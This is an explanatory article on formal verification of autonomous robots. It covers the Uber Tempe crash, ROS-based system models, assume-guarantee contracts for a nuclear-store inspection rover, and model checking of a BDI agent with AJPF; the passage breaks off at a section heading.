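# Verifying autonomous robots that contain rational agents and learned perception

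## The parts of an autonomous robot and what verification can show

An autonomous robot, such as a self-driving car, an inspection rover or a household assistant, senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Verifying a robot means showing that it does what its designers require. Engineers have good methods for verifying ordinary programs, because they can read the instructions and reason about their effects. Many robots also contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Some contain a rational agent, a program that uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans to choose actions. To verify the whole robot, engineers must first decide how to represent these components in the analysis, and any guarantee they obtain depends on that choice.

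### The Tempe collision

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

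The software predicted an object's path from the typical goal for its class and the positions where the sensors had already located it. A vehicle in a lane, for example, was expected to continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again. The timeline shows how this rule affected the tracking of a pedestrian.

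| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
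| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never predicted that a person would walk across the road. It never assigned the class "pedestrian", and that class might not have been enough to produce the prediction, because the designers had given pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could project such a crossing only from measured velocity, and only while the classification stayed the same.

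The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, built up at a limited rate, could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Those braking limits give a calculated stopping distance of about 42 metres from 45 mph, or a little over two seconds of travel at that speed, and the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

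The NTSB identified the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The crash matters for verification because the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the whole trip. The sensors located the woman, but the classifier repeatedly misclassified her in different ways. The path predictor handled those changing classes as designed, so an engineer who checked it alone against its design would have passed it.

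Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the new version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the repaired predictor would have helped with the old classifier.

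### From sensor to wheels and back

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a structure typical of autonomous vehicles. Its *Architecture 1.0* describes a chain that starts with sensing, where drivers for cameras, radar and lidar deliver raw measurements. Perception turns these into a list of objects around the vehicle, in stages set out in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. Detection finds the position, shape and class of each object in a single frame. Tracking links the detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Prediction extends each track into the future, by default along the lanes of a stored map. Planning then computes a route and a trajectory, and control computes the commands that make the vehicle follow the trajectory.

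Somewhere in this chain the robot must choose what to do, such as whether to overtake or wait, or whether to continue its mission or turn back. Autoware makes that choice within planning, while other robots have a separate component for it. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon assumes a decision layer that selects goals and plans, above a control layer that handles moving and avoiding obstacles. A rational agent belongs in the decision layer, and Dixon's proofs concern only that layer.

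The chain is a closed loop, because commands move the robot and the next camera image depends on its new position. Suppose a network misjudges a car's position in its lane by 20 centimetres. The controller steers to correct an error that does not exist, and the camera now views the road from an unusual angle, at which the network may do worse. Or the next image may be easy, so that the estimate recovers and the controller steers back before anything goes wrong. Accuracy on a fixed collection of images cannot distinguish these two outcomes, because the images don't change with the network's estimates. Most of the properties that matter for safety are properties of the whole loop.

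### ROS and its graph

Much robot software, including Autoware, runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is a framework for building a robot's software out of many communicating programs, called nodes. Each node should do one logical thing, according to *Nodes* in the documentation for ROS 2, the current generation of the framework. Nodes exchange data over named channels called topics. A node publishes messages to a topic, and any node subscribed to that topic receives them, without either needing to know about the other.

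In the ROS 2 tutorial *Understanding topics*, one node reads the keyboard's arrow keys and publishes velocities to the topic `/turtle1/cmd_vel`. Another node draws a turtle on the screen, subscribes to that topic and moves the turtle accordingly. The tool `rqt_graph` inspects the running system and draws the two nodes with an arrow between them. If the user starts a third program that listens to the same topic, it appears in the drawing too.

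This drawing, the ROS graph, is a good starting point for verification because it comes from the running software, but a real vehicle's graph is so large that engineers simplify it. Autoware's *Node diagram* shows perception publishing predicted objects to planning on one topic and planning publishing a trajectory to control on another. According to the *Node diagram*, a running system has many more nodes than the diagram's thirty or so boxes. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) delete nodes that are simple or well proven and merge related ones. Engineers then verify the simplified diagram of components and connections, called the system model.

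### Two ways for a component to escape the model

Rational agents often run outside ROS because programmers write them in specialised languages with their own interpreters. Some image-processing programs that use machine learning also run outside it. `rqt_graph` shows only the components that take part in ROS, so an engineer who relied on it alone could verify every component shown and still miss the program that decides what the robot does. Luckcuck and colleagues add the missing components to the system model by hand.

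The graph can also include a component but reveal almost nothing about how it behaves. In Autoware, the program that finds objects in lidar data is an ordinary node with ordinary topics. It loads a file of trained weights, runs the measurements through the network those weights define, and publishes the result. A start-up setting of the form type/name selects the network, and the output topic is named after the type alone. Autoware's *lidar centerpoint*, the documentation of an older release, lists two trained models for this node, one trained on about 39,000 lidar frames and the other on about 121,000 frames, mostly from a different collection. Swapping the models changes which pedestrians the vehicle detects without changing the node's code.

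The two problems need different remedies. Once an engineer has added a missing agent to the model, the agent's beliefs, goals and plans can be read, and ordinary methods of proof can be applied to them. The lidar detector is already in the model, but its code does not show what the network does, so the engineer needs a separate statement of that. A robot can have both problems at once if its network runs outside ROS.

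Learned components also appear outside perception. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes version 2.0, which adds AI planning alongside the older rule-based planner. The design includes a selector that checks candidate trajectories and picks one, but the selector does not run yet in release 2.0.0.

### Writing down what the robot should do

All verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the robot should do. "Stop for pedestrians" is not precise: it leaves open how soon, and for which pedestrians. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. The survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, defines the operators with the help of a robot that moves around an office. Three symbols are enough for most purposes, with ¬ standing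 for "not":

- □ means "always". □ ¬collision: at every moment from now on, the robot is not in a collision.
- ◇ means "eventually". ◇ in_break_room: the robot is in the break room now or will be at some later moment.
- ⇒ means "implies". room_busy ⇒ ¬in_room: if the conference room is busy, the robot is not in it.

They combine. □(room_busy ⇒ ¬in_room) requires the robot to keep out of the busy conference room at all times.

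"Eventually" (◇) sets no deadline. The Tempe car satisfied the specification pedestrian_ahead ⇒ ◇ brake even though the operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. Luckcuck and colleagues use ◇ deliberately, because each node takes some time to compute and they don't know exactly how long. They expect engineers to replace it with real time limits later. A variant, Signal Temporal Logic, includes the limit in the symbol, so ◇<sub>[0,1]</sub> brake requires braking within one second.

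A specification can also be precise and wrong. Dixon distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers are building the system right, from validation, which checks whether they are building the right system. Uber's omission of people who cross away from crosswalks was a failure of validation, so a proof that the software matched its design would not have exposed it.

### What each method can establish

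Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. It works on any component because the tester doesn't need to look inside, and for large neural networks it is often the only practical method. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but a passed test covers only the case tried. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the accident, according to the NTSB. Simulation makes it easier to try many more cases but requires further assumptions. After the accident, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it offers little evidence about how the car would behave when perception goes wrong. Falsification is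 a more aggressive form of testing, in which a program searches for a case that violates the specification. Such a case may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

Model checking explores every state that a model can reach. The engineer supplies the model and a property, and the tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. Dixon reports an example with Care-O-bot, a household robot whose decisions came from 31 prioritised behaviours. One of them sends the robot to the living room to announce that the fridge door is open. The property was roughly this:

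(door_open ∧ ¬user_alerted) ⇒ ◇(in_living_room ∧ ◇ say_door_open)

where ∧ means "and". The model had 130,593 reachable states, and after 11 seconds the tool returned "false". Behaviours of higher priority run first, so an open door does not ensure that the announcement ever gets its turn. With the extra condition that the robot had already scheduled the announcement, the property came out true. The result covers every state of the model, but the model contained no person and little detail about timing. The team did find a small bug in the robot's behaviours, a wrongly set flag, and they found it by reading them. There is also a limit of size, because the number of states multiplies with each added detail.

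Theorem proving avoids that limit. A person, usually with software that checks each step, derives the property from a mathematical description of the system, and one proof can cover infinitely many cases. Luckcuck and colleagues describe earlier work on a rover's route planner in which a model checker could not handle grids larger than 4 × 4 squares, but a proof covered grids of any size. To obtain the proof, the engineers had to replace the planner with a more abstract description, so the proof applies to that description.

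Neither of these exhaustive methods works on large vision networks in its usual form. Manganaris and colleagues point to the networks' complexity and to their fragility when inputs differ from the training data. An older and more basic problem is that nobody can write a formula over pixel values that defines when an image contains a pedestrian, so there is no property to prove.

Run-time verification checks the robot while it operates. A monitor reads the messages between components and reports any that violate the specification. It checks what actually happens and needs no model of the network or the world. However, it cannot establish anything about future behaviour, and it reports a violation only after it has occurred, so something else must still bring the robot to safety. It can also never detect that a plain "eventually" property has failed, because the awaited event might still happen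 later. Finally, it can check only what the messages contain. A monitor on Uber's perception output could have reported that the object's class kept changing, but it could not have detected that "bicycle" was wrong.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The guarantee that sounds strongest is that a property holds in every case in a model. Model checking and theorem proving both provide this guarantee, and the result about Care-O-bot's announcement is an example. Its weakness is that the model may not match the robot. If the real robot can enter a state that the model lacks, the proof does not cover that state.

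Some guarantees hold for every input in a range. For example, an engineer might prove that a particular network outputs "brake" for all distances from 0 to 30 metres and all speeds from 5 to 20 metres per second. Such a proof can apply to the network itself, including its weights, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the range. Someone must also be able to describe the range, which is easy for distance and speed but very hard for images of a street at night.

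Other guarantees come with a stated probability, which usually rests on measured error rates. They are only as reliable as the measurements and the assumptions used to combine them. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 100. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. But whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame tends to hide her in the next, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. A network's score for its own output can't replace a measured error rate. For example, Autoware's lidar detector messages have a field named "existence probability", but the documentation warns that it holds the network's classification confidence, not a probability.

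The last kind holds only while a monitor detects no violation. In the method of Luckcuck and colleagues, a property of the whole robot follows from properties of its nodes, so it holds as long as no monitor detects a violation. This still depends on the argument that connects the nodes, and on assumptions about the surroundings that the monitors may not check.

A single robot commonly needs several of these at once, and the combined guarantee is weaker than the strongest one. For example, a planner may be safe in every case of its model, provided that the detector is right. If tests show that the detector is right 99 times in 100, the engineer can make only a probabilistic claim about the whole robot.

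## A nuclear-store inspection rover: adding the missing components to the model

Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, inspecting a nuclear waste store. A rational agent outside ROS decides where the rover goes, so the engineers have to add the agent to the system model themselves. They can then state what each component should do and try to derive the whole rover's behaviour from those statements. The work began in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in August 2026.

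The rover has to measure radiation at 12 waypoints. A further waypoint, number 0, is the door, which serves as entrance, exit and decontamination zone. The team took an existing simulation of the store, built in the 3D simulator Gazebo, and added the agent. They did not simulate the battery, and they assume that it lasts for the whole mission. The rover has four requirements:

1. It inspects each waypoint, provided that the radiation there is not high ("red").
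2. It needs to inspect each waypoint at least once.
3. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, it gives up the mission and returns to the entrance.
4. Eventually it has inspected all the waypoints, or the mission has failed because of high radiation.

### From the ROS graph to four nodes

The method turns a ROS graph into a system model in four steps. Engineers first generate the graph with `rqt_graph`, and if it is simple enough they can use it unchanged. Otherwise they remove nodes that have proved reliable in wide use, and nodes too simple to affect what they want to verify. They then combine related nodes into compound nodes, keeping the behaviour that matters. Finally, they add external nodes for programs that run outside ROS, and describe how each communicates with the rest.

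The rover's graph contains mostly standard packages. The team merged the wheel-speed controllers with `move_base`, a widely used package that plans and follows paths, into a compound node called Navigation. The method's instructions give `move_base` as an example of a node reliable enough to remove, but the team had good reason to keep it, because the agent has to know when the rover has arrived. They merged the nodes for the inertial sensor and for odometry, which estimates movement from wheel rotation, into Localisation. A third compound node, Radiation Sensor, takes a measurement and classifies it.

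The fourth node, Agent, is the external one and represents a program in Gwendolen, a language for writing rational agents in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. The Agent receives reports from Navigation and Radiation Sensor and issues one of two commands: move to a place or inspect a waypoint. All four requirements concern these choices.

Adding the node takes little effort, but the accuracy of its description depends on the person who writes it. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that nothing automatically connects their specifications to the running program. They assume a translation between the two, which can be fiddly. For instance, a move command in the specification contains a pair of coordinates, but the corresponding ROS message contains the word "move" and a waypoint number, so a special rule has to look up the coordinates on the map. If that rule were wrong, a proof about the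 specification would not apply to the rover.

The method's other typical kind of external node is image processing with machine learning, but this rover has none. Its system model includes no camera, and it uses two fixed thresholds to convert a radiation reading into a colour. The example therefore shows how to add a hand-written agent, whose plans an engineer can read, but provides no evidence about adding a learned component.

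### A contract for each node

For every node in the model, the engineers write a contract with two parts. The assumption A describes the inputs for which the node should work, and the guarantee G describes what the node then does. For an input i and an output o, the contract means:

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

If the input satisfies the assumption, the node eventually produces an output that satisfies the guarantee. Otherwise, the contract places no restriction on the node.

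The full definition treats inputs and outputs as queues. The node takes the first item from its input queue, works on it, and eventually adds a result to its output queue. In symbols, where [i | S] is a queue with i at the front and S behind it:

InStream([i | S]) ∧ A(i) ∧ OutStream(T) ⇒ ◇(InStream(S) ∧ G(o) ∧ OutStream([o | T]))

Each contract therefore consumes one item and produces at most one. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that this makes bursts of data and asynchronous messages hard to handle, although engineers can sometimes rearrange the data beforehand.

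The assumptions and guarantees are formulas of first-order logic, which adds "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to the usual "and", "or" and "not". One of the Agent's guarantees is a good example. In it, wayP is the map from coordinates to waypoint numbers:

∀ x, y, i: (at(x, y) ∧ wayP(x, y) = i ∧ ¬inspected(i)) ⇒ command = inspect(i)

For every position and every number i, if the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the Agent's command is to inspect that waypoint. This formula, like other guarantees in the example, mentions the Agent's inputs as well as its output, so the notation G(o) is a slight simplification.

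Engineers write the formulas in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a plain-text language the team designed for the purpose. An RCL contract lists a node's inputs and outputs with their types, names the ROS topics that carry them, and gives the assumptions and guarantees. For instance, the Agent's only assumption is `assume( in.radiationStatus in {red, orange, green} )`. The team's tool Vanda checks a contract's grammar and can generate run-time monitors from it.

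The rover's four contracts come to this:

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | There is exactly one estimated position. |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position. | It reports "at (x, y)" exactly when the command is to move to (x, y) and the estimated position is (x, y). |
| Radiation Sensor | The reading r is zero or more. | On a command to inspect waypoint i, it marks i as inspected and reports green if r is below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red from 250. |
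| Agent | The radiation status is red, orange or green. | (1) At an inspected waypoint with a green status, it commands a move to the next waypoint, or to the door if there is none. (2) At an uninspected waypoint, it commands an inspection. (3) If the status is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, it commands a move to the door. |

Suppose the rover arrives at waypoint 4. The Agent commands an inspection, and the sensor reads 90. Radiation Sensor marks the waypoint as inspected and reports green, so the Agent commands a move to waypoint 5. If the sensor read 130 instead, Radiation Sensor would report orange, and the Agent would send the rover back to the door.

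Localisation guarantees only that it gives a single position, not that the position is correct, so a node that always gave the position of the door would satisfy the guarantee. Navigation then compares this estimate with where the Agent sent the rover. None of the four contracts mentions the rover's actual position. If the estimate is three metres out, the rover can measure radiation in the wrong part of the store and record waypoint 5 as inspected without violating any contract.

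The forerunner of this method did try to tie a contract to the real world. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler rover that crosses a grid. A Detection component turns camera input into a list of obstacles, a planner proposes paths around them, and an agent picks the shortest path. Detection's contract guarantees that it reports an obstacle at a grid point if one is really there. Together, the three components' contracts imply that, given valid camera input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path to the goal.

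Cardoso and colleagues verify the planner and the agent with formal methods but leave Detection to testing, because it may contain a learning component that nobody can verify formally. Testers can use Detection's contract to determine exactly what to check. But the derivation assumes that Detection always satisfies the contract, and tests can show only that it did so in the cases tried. If Detection misses a single obstacle, the planner can produce a path straight through it, even though every proof about the planner still holds.

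Cardoso and colleagues suggest that using several methods on each component raises confidence, because proofs usually concern a simplified model while tests can run the real code. That seems right, but they do not quantify or even rank how much confidence an engineer should have in a conclusion that rests on two proofs and a set of tests. Six years later, Luckcuck and colleagues still list the question as future work.

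### Combining the contracts

To reach a conclusion about the whole rover, the engineers combine the contracts by rules of inference. The simplest rule covers a chain, in which one node's output is the next node's input. For two nodes it requires:

- A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁), the contract of the first node
- A₂(i₂) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂), the contract of the second node
- o₁ = i₂, the connection between them
- G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂), a proof that the first node's guarantee is enough for the second node's assumption

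The conclusion is A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂). If the first node's input satisfies that node's assumption, the node's guarantee holds at some later time. At that time the second node's assumption also holds, so its guarantee holds at some time after that. Longer chains work the same way, and a similar rule covers a node whose output branches to several others.

The rule for joined inputs applies to the Agent because it receives input from two nodes. This rule requires a proof that the guarantees of all the supplying nodes together imply the receiving node's assumption. It then follows that if every supplying node's assumption holds, the receiving node's guarantee eventually holds.

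Joined inputs raise a timing problem. "Eventually p" and "eventually q" do not imply that p and q are ever true together, since p might stop being true before q becomes true. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that a node's outputs persist once it has produced them.

The rover depends on this assumption because the Agent can leave waypoint 4 only when "at waypoint 4" and "waypoint 4 inspected" are both true. Navigation's guarantee makes "at waypoint 4" true exactly when the current command is a move to waypoint 4, so it becomes false as soon as the Agent commands an inspection. The contracts work together only if Navigation's earlier report continues to hold, or if inspection commands never reach Navigation.

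The published derivation applies the rule for joined inputs to the Agent. In the derivation below, the subscripts N, R and A stand for Navigation, Radiation Sensor and Agent, and ∃! means "there is exactly one".

1. **Contracts.** Navigation: (∃! x, y: position(x, y)) ⇒ ◇G<sub>N</sub>. Radiation Sensor: 0 ≤ r ⇒ ◇G<sub>R</sub>. Agent: status ∈ {red, orange, green} ⇒ ◇G<sub>A</sub>.
2. **Connection.** The Agent's inputs are the outputs of Navigation and Radiation Sensor combined.
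3. **Proof obligation.** G<sub>N</sub> ∧ G<sub>R</sub> ⇒ status ∈ {red, orange, green}.
4. **Conclusion.** (∃! x, y: position(x, y)) ∧ 0 ≤ r ⇒ ◇G<sub>A</sub>.

So if the rover has a unique estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent's guarantee eventually holds.

The connection in step 2 is not quite exact, because the Agent also takes as input a map from coordinates to waypoint numbers, which neither Navigation nor Radiation Sensor supplies. The waypoints do not move, so an engineer could fix this by treating the map as a constant.

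Only step 3 needs proof, and the proof is trivial because the contracts declare the radiation status as a variable with three possible values, red, orange and green, so it always has one of them. The proof doesn't use the thresholds 120 and 250 that appear in the formula. If someone changed 250 to 2,500 by mistake, so that the rover treated a dangerous reading as a moderate one, the same derivation would still be valid. The derivation does show that the connections are type-correct and that the Agent's assumption always holds, which is useful when independently written components have to fit together. But nearly everything of interest about the rover's behaviour is in G<sub>A</sub>, which the derivation takes from the Agent's contract without examining it. Separate checks on the agent program have to show that the Agent satisfies that contract.

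### Deadlines, progress and loops

The ◇ in the conclusion sets no deadline. If the sensor reads 260 at waypoint 7, the contracts allow the Agent to wait an hour before it sends the rover to the door, although the danger from radiation grows with exposure time. Each extra node in a chain adds a delay of unknown length, so engineers who replace ◇ with time limits have to add up the limits along the chain.

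A more serious gap is that the contracts do not require the rover to reach any waypoint. Navigation guarantees a correct comparison between the estimated position and the commanded one, but it does not guarantee that the rover ever arrives after a command to move. Suppose the wheels jam just after the Agent sends the rover to waypoint 1, while the radiation status is green. Localisation still gives a single position, and Navigation correctly reports that the rover is not at waypoint 1. Radiation Sensor has received no command to inspect, and the Agent is not at any waypoint, so neither has anything to do. Every node satisfies its contract in its intended sense, yet the rover violates the fourth requirement by neither finishing the mission nor abandoning it because of radiation.

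Luckcuck and colleagues describe the Agent's guarantees as supporting the four requirements, and the word is well chosen. The guarantees are the right decisions for a rover that moves when told to. In the team's simulation tests the rover did drive to its targets, but nobody can derive the fourth requirement from the contracts until Navigation's contract includes something like this:

command = move(x, y) ⇒ ◇at(x, y)

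Even that addition would not be enough, because the rules as stated handle only a single pass through the system. A complete mission takes about 25 commands: 12 moves, 12 inspections and the return to the door. Each command affects what the Agent receives next. For example, the Agent sends Navigation a destination, and Navigation reports back when the rover arrives.

Loops of this kind can cause problems for reasoning with assumptions and guarantees. Suppose one robot arm must release a part once a second arm has gripped it, and the second arm must grip the part once the first has released it. Both arms satisfy their contracts even if the part never moves. In symbols, G₂ ⇒ ◇G₁ and G₁ ⇒ ◇G₂ can both be true when neither G₁ nor G₂ ever happens. Luckcuck and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that contracts do not depend on one another in a circle, and leave circular dependence to future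 work.

The published derivation avoids circular reasoning even though the Agent and Navigation pass data to each other, which appears to break this assumption. Navigation's only assumption is about the estimated position, which comes from Localisation, and Radiation Sensor's only assumption is about the reading, which comes from the store. Neither assumes anything about the Agent's commands, so the Agent's guarantee can be proved without first assuming it. This approach limits the conclusion to a single command, so the mission as a whole remains unproved.

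To prove something about the whole mission, an engineer would have to reason about the loop itself, using two things that the contracts lack. The first is an invariant, a property that holds when the mission starts and that every trip round the loop preserves. A suitable invariant would be that the rover has inspected all the waypoints before the current one and found them green. The second is a measure of progress, to rule out the case in which every component waits. The number of uninspected waypoints would do, because it falls by one on each trip and cannot fall below zero. With the stronger contract for Navigation, the invariant and the measure would show that the rover either inspects all 12 waypoints or turns back. This argument is not difficult, and it would do much more to connect the components to the mission than the check that a colour is one of three colours.

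### Contradictions in the Agent's contract

The wording of the Agent's third guarantee in the table above follows the English version that Luckcuck and colleagues give. The formula printed beside it is different. Slightly shortened, with ∨ for "or", it reads:

∀ i: (status ∈ {red, orange} ∨ ¬∃ x, y: wayP(x, y) = i + 1) ⇒ command = move to waypoint 0

The second half of the condition should express that no waypoints remain, but nothing in the formula connects i with the rover's current waypoint. The formula has to hold for every number i at all times, so it has to hold for i = 12 while the rover is at waypoint 4. There is no waypoint 13, so the condition is true, and the Agent must command a move to the door. The formula therefore requires this command wherever the rover is and whatever the radiation.

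This contradicts the other two guarantees. At waypoint 4, before the inspection, the second guarantee requires the command "inspect 4". After a green reading, the first guarantee requires a move to waypoint 5. The Agent issues one command at a time, so no program can satisfy the contract as printed, which the published derivation uses as a premise.

The error in the printed third guarantee is almost certainly clerical. The formula introduces a position (x′, y′) but never uses it, whereas the first two guarantees use the same variables to specify that the rover is at waypoint i. Restoring "at(x′, y′) ∧ wayP(x′, y′) = i" to the part about remaining waypoints removes the contradiction. The error had little effect on the rest of the work, because the team left the faulty part out of the versions they used to check the agent program and generate the monitor, and a separate property covered the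 return from the last waypoint.

A smaller conflict between the second and third guarantees remains after the repair. The second requires the Agent to inspect any uninspected waypoint, whatever the radiation status, while the third requires it to head for the door when the status is orange or red. If the rover is at an uninspected waypoint with an orange status, the two guarantees require different commands. The team's formal check of the agent program avoids this by adding the condition that there is no danger, but the contract lacks that condition.

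The rules for combining contracts could not have revealed either problem, because they represent the Agent's guarantee as a single symbol, G<sub>A</sub>, without using its contents. Finding such problems requires a separate check that all the guarantees can be true together. Cardoso and colleagues check the contracts for consistency before verifying any components, and the case of i = 12 shows why that check should come first. An automatic solver should find the conflict easily. Luckcuck and colleagues apply their rules by hand but plan to automate them.

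The contract also conflicts with the first requirement. Under that requirement, the rover may skip a waypoint only if the radiation is red, but under the contract it also returns to the door when the radiation is orange. Suppose the sensor reads 130 at waypoint 3, and waypoints 4 to 12 are all safe. The rover satisfies the contract by returning to the door, but it leaves nine safe waypoints uninspected and so breaks the requirement. Turning back early may well be the better policy in a nuclear store, in which case the requirement should change. Only someone who knows what the operators want can decide that, so this is a question of what Dixon calls validation.

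### Which other robots the method fits

Luckcuck and colleagues also apply their rules to a second rover, which visits waypoints on a grid and recharges its battery. Its engineers modelled it in Simulink, a tool for designing control systems, without using ROS. The rules still work because the Simulink components exchange inputs and outputs much as ROS nodes do. The team derives from the components' contracts that the rover's plans avoid obstacles and that the rover stays at the charger until its battery is full.

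An earlier verification of the same rover had proved a stronger property, that the battery never runs out, which the new rules did not yield. In the earlier work, the engineers first wrote down the property they wanted for the whole rover, then used a tool to check whether the component contracts implied it. The new rules start from the contracts and combine them to see what follows. Luckcuck and colleagues consider this more flexible and argue that it could reveal properties nobody had thought to ask for. That may be true for a system assembled from independently developed parts. But when a rover's most important requirement is already known, starting from that requirement seems safer, because engineers can then learn from a failed proof that a contract is missing something. This approach would have exposed the Jackal's missing guarantee of arrival.

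To find out how widely the approach applies, the team reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems that they had collected for a survey published in 2019. They judged that it would fit the systems in 20 of the papers, only three of which involved ROS nodes. Another 20 papers concerned swarms or other distributed systems, whose overall behaviour comes from an unspecified number of similar components. The rules cannot handle these because each rule requires a fixed list of nodes and connections. Four papers dealt with systems that had no separate modules to write contracts for.

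Nine more papers were borderline. They involved groups of a fixed size, such as several robots or the devices in a smart home, and the researchers expect the approach could treat each member as a component with its own components. They also classed an analysis of a failed verification as borderline. These categories add up to at most 54 papers, so the account leaves at least two unexplained.

The count is a fairly generous estimate of the approach's scope. For most of the 20 papers, the team judged from the description that contracts would be possible, which is much easier than writing them and proving something useful. The sample also consists of systems that somebody had already tried to verify, and it predates the recent spread of large learned models in robotics. A robot whose main component is a neural network could still formally fit the approach, with a contract attached to the network,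 but someone would have to find a guarantee that the network actually satisfies.

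## The inspection rover's agent: proving what it will decide

The derivation for the rover assumed that the Agent satisfies its contract. To show that it does, Luckcuck and colleagues used a model checker that runs the agent program itself against the inputs it might receive. They could do this because the agent is a BDI program, a set of short rules that a person can read and a tool can execute.

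### Beliefs, goals and plans

BDI programming takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan, but the words have modest technical meanings. A belief is an entry in the agent's store of facts, and it may be false. A desire, or goal, is something the agent has to achieve. An intention is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan. Programmers usually write the plans in advance. In Gwendolen a plan has this form:

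`trigger : { guard } <- body`

The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply, and the body lists the steps to carry out. Slightly shortened, the plan that sends the rover to the exit is:

`+danger_red : { ~B going(0), B coordinates(0, X, Y) } <- +going(0), move(X, Y)`

Here + adds an entry, B asks whether the agent believes something, and ~ means "not". When the belief `danger_red` arrives and the agent is not already heading for waypoint 0, the door, it looks up the door's coordinates, records that it is going there and sends the move command. A matching plan deals with `danger_orange`. The other plans are:

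| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: inspect waypoint L | No danger, not going to the door, coordinates of L known | Record "going to L"; send the move command |
| New belief: the move succeeded | Going to L, and M is the next waypoint after L | Delete "going to L"; inspect; record "L inspected"; adopt the goal of inspecting M |
| New belief: the move succeeded | Going to the door | Print "Decontamination"; do nothing |
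| New belief: the move failed | Going to some waypoint | Print "Failure" |

The agent starts with the goal of inspecting waypoint 1, and each successful inspection creates the next goal. If the sensor reports red at waypoint 4, the guard on the goal of inspecting waypoint 5 fails, and the agent follows the exit plan instead.

The contracts do not require the rover to ever arrive anywhere, and the last row of the table relates to this gap. When Navigation reports a failed move, the agent prints a word and issues no further command. Unless a danger belief arrives later, the rover stays where it is.

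### Running the program on every combination of beliefs

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) explores the program itself, whereas most model checkers explore a model that someone has written to represent it. Gwendolen's interpreter runs on Java, and AJPF executes it on a special Java virtual machine that records each point where the run could have gone differently, then returns and tries the alternatives.

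The checker cannot execute a radiation sensor or a nuclear store, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace everything outside the agent with a small program that supplies beliefs. They first work out from the surrounding software which beliefs could arrive. Each time the agent acts, the program supplies a random subset of those beliefs. The checker explores every possible choice, so it covers every combination of beliefs in every order. With n possible beliefs, there are 2ⁿ combinations after each action. Neither the agent's behaviour nor the proof depends on whether a belief came from a Geiger counter or a neural network.

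Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example of an agent with one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. The two beliefs give four combinations. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the agent drives at the obstacle, but only when it holds both beliefs. Dennis describes such errors, in which several events coincide, as typical of those the method detects.

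Model checking also finds errors in programs that people have already tested. Dennis and colleagues checked an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines when a thruster breaks. Earlier tests had included simulations with deliberate hardware faults and trials on physical models. The model checker still found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan, such as when a thruster reported another fault after the agent had repaired it. The team wrote extra plans for these situations.

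The claim to cover every order of events is limited because Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous. In their model, new beliefs arrive only when the agent acts, so the check doesn't cover a danger report that arrives while the agent is choosing a plan.

### Turning the contract into properties

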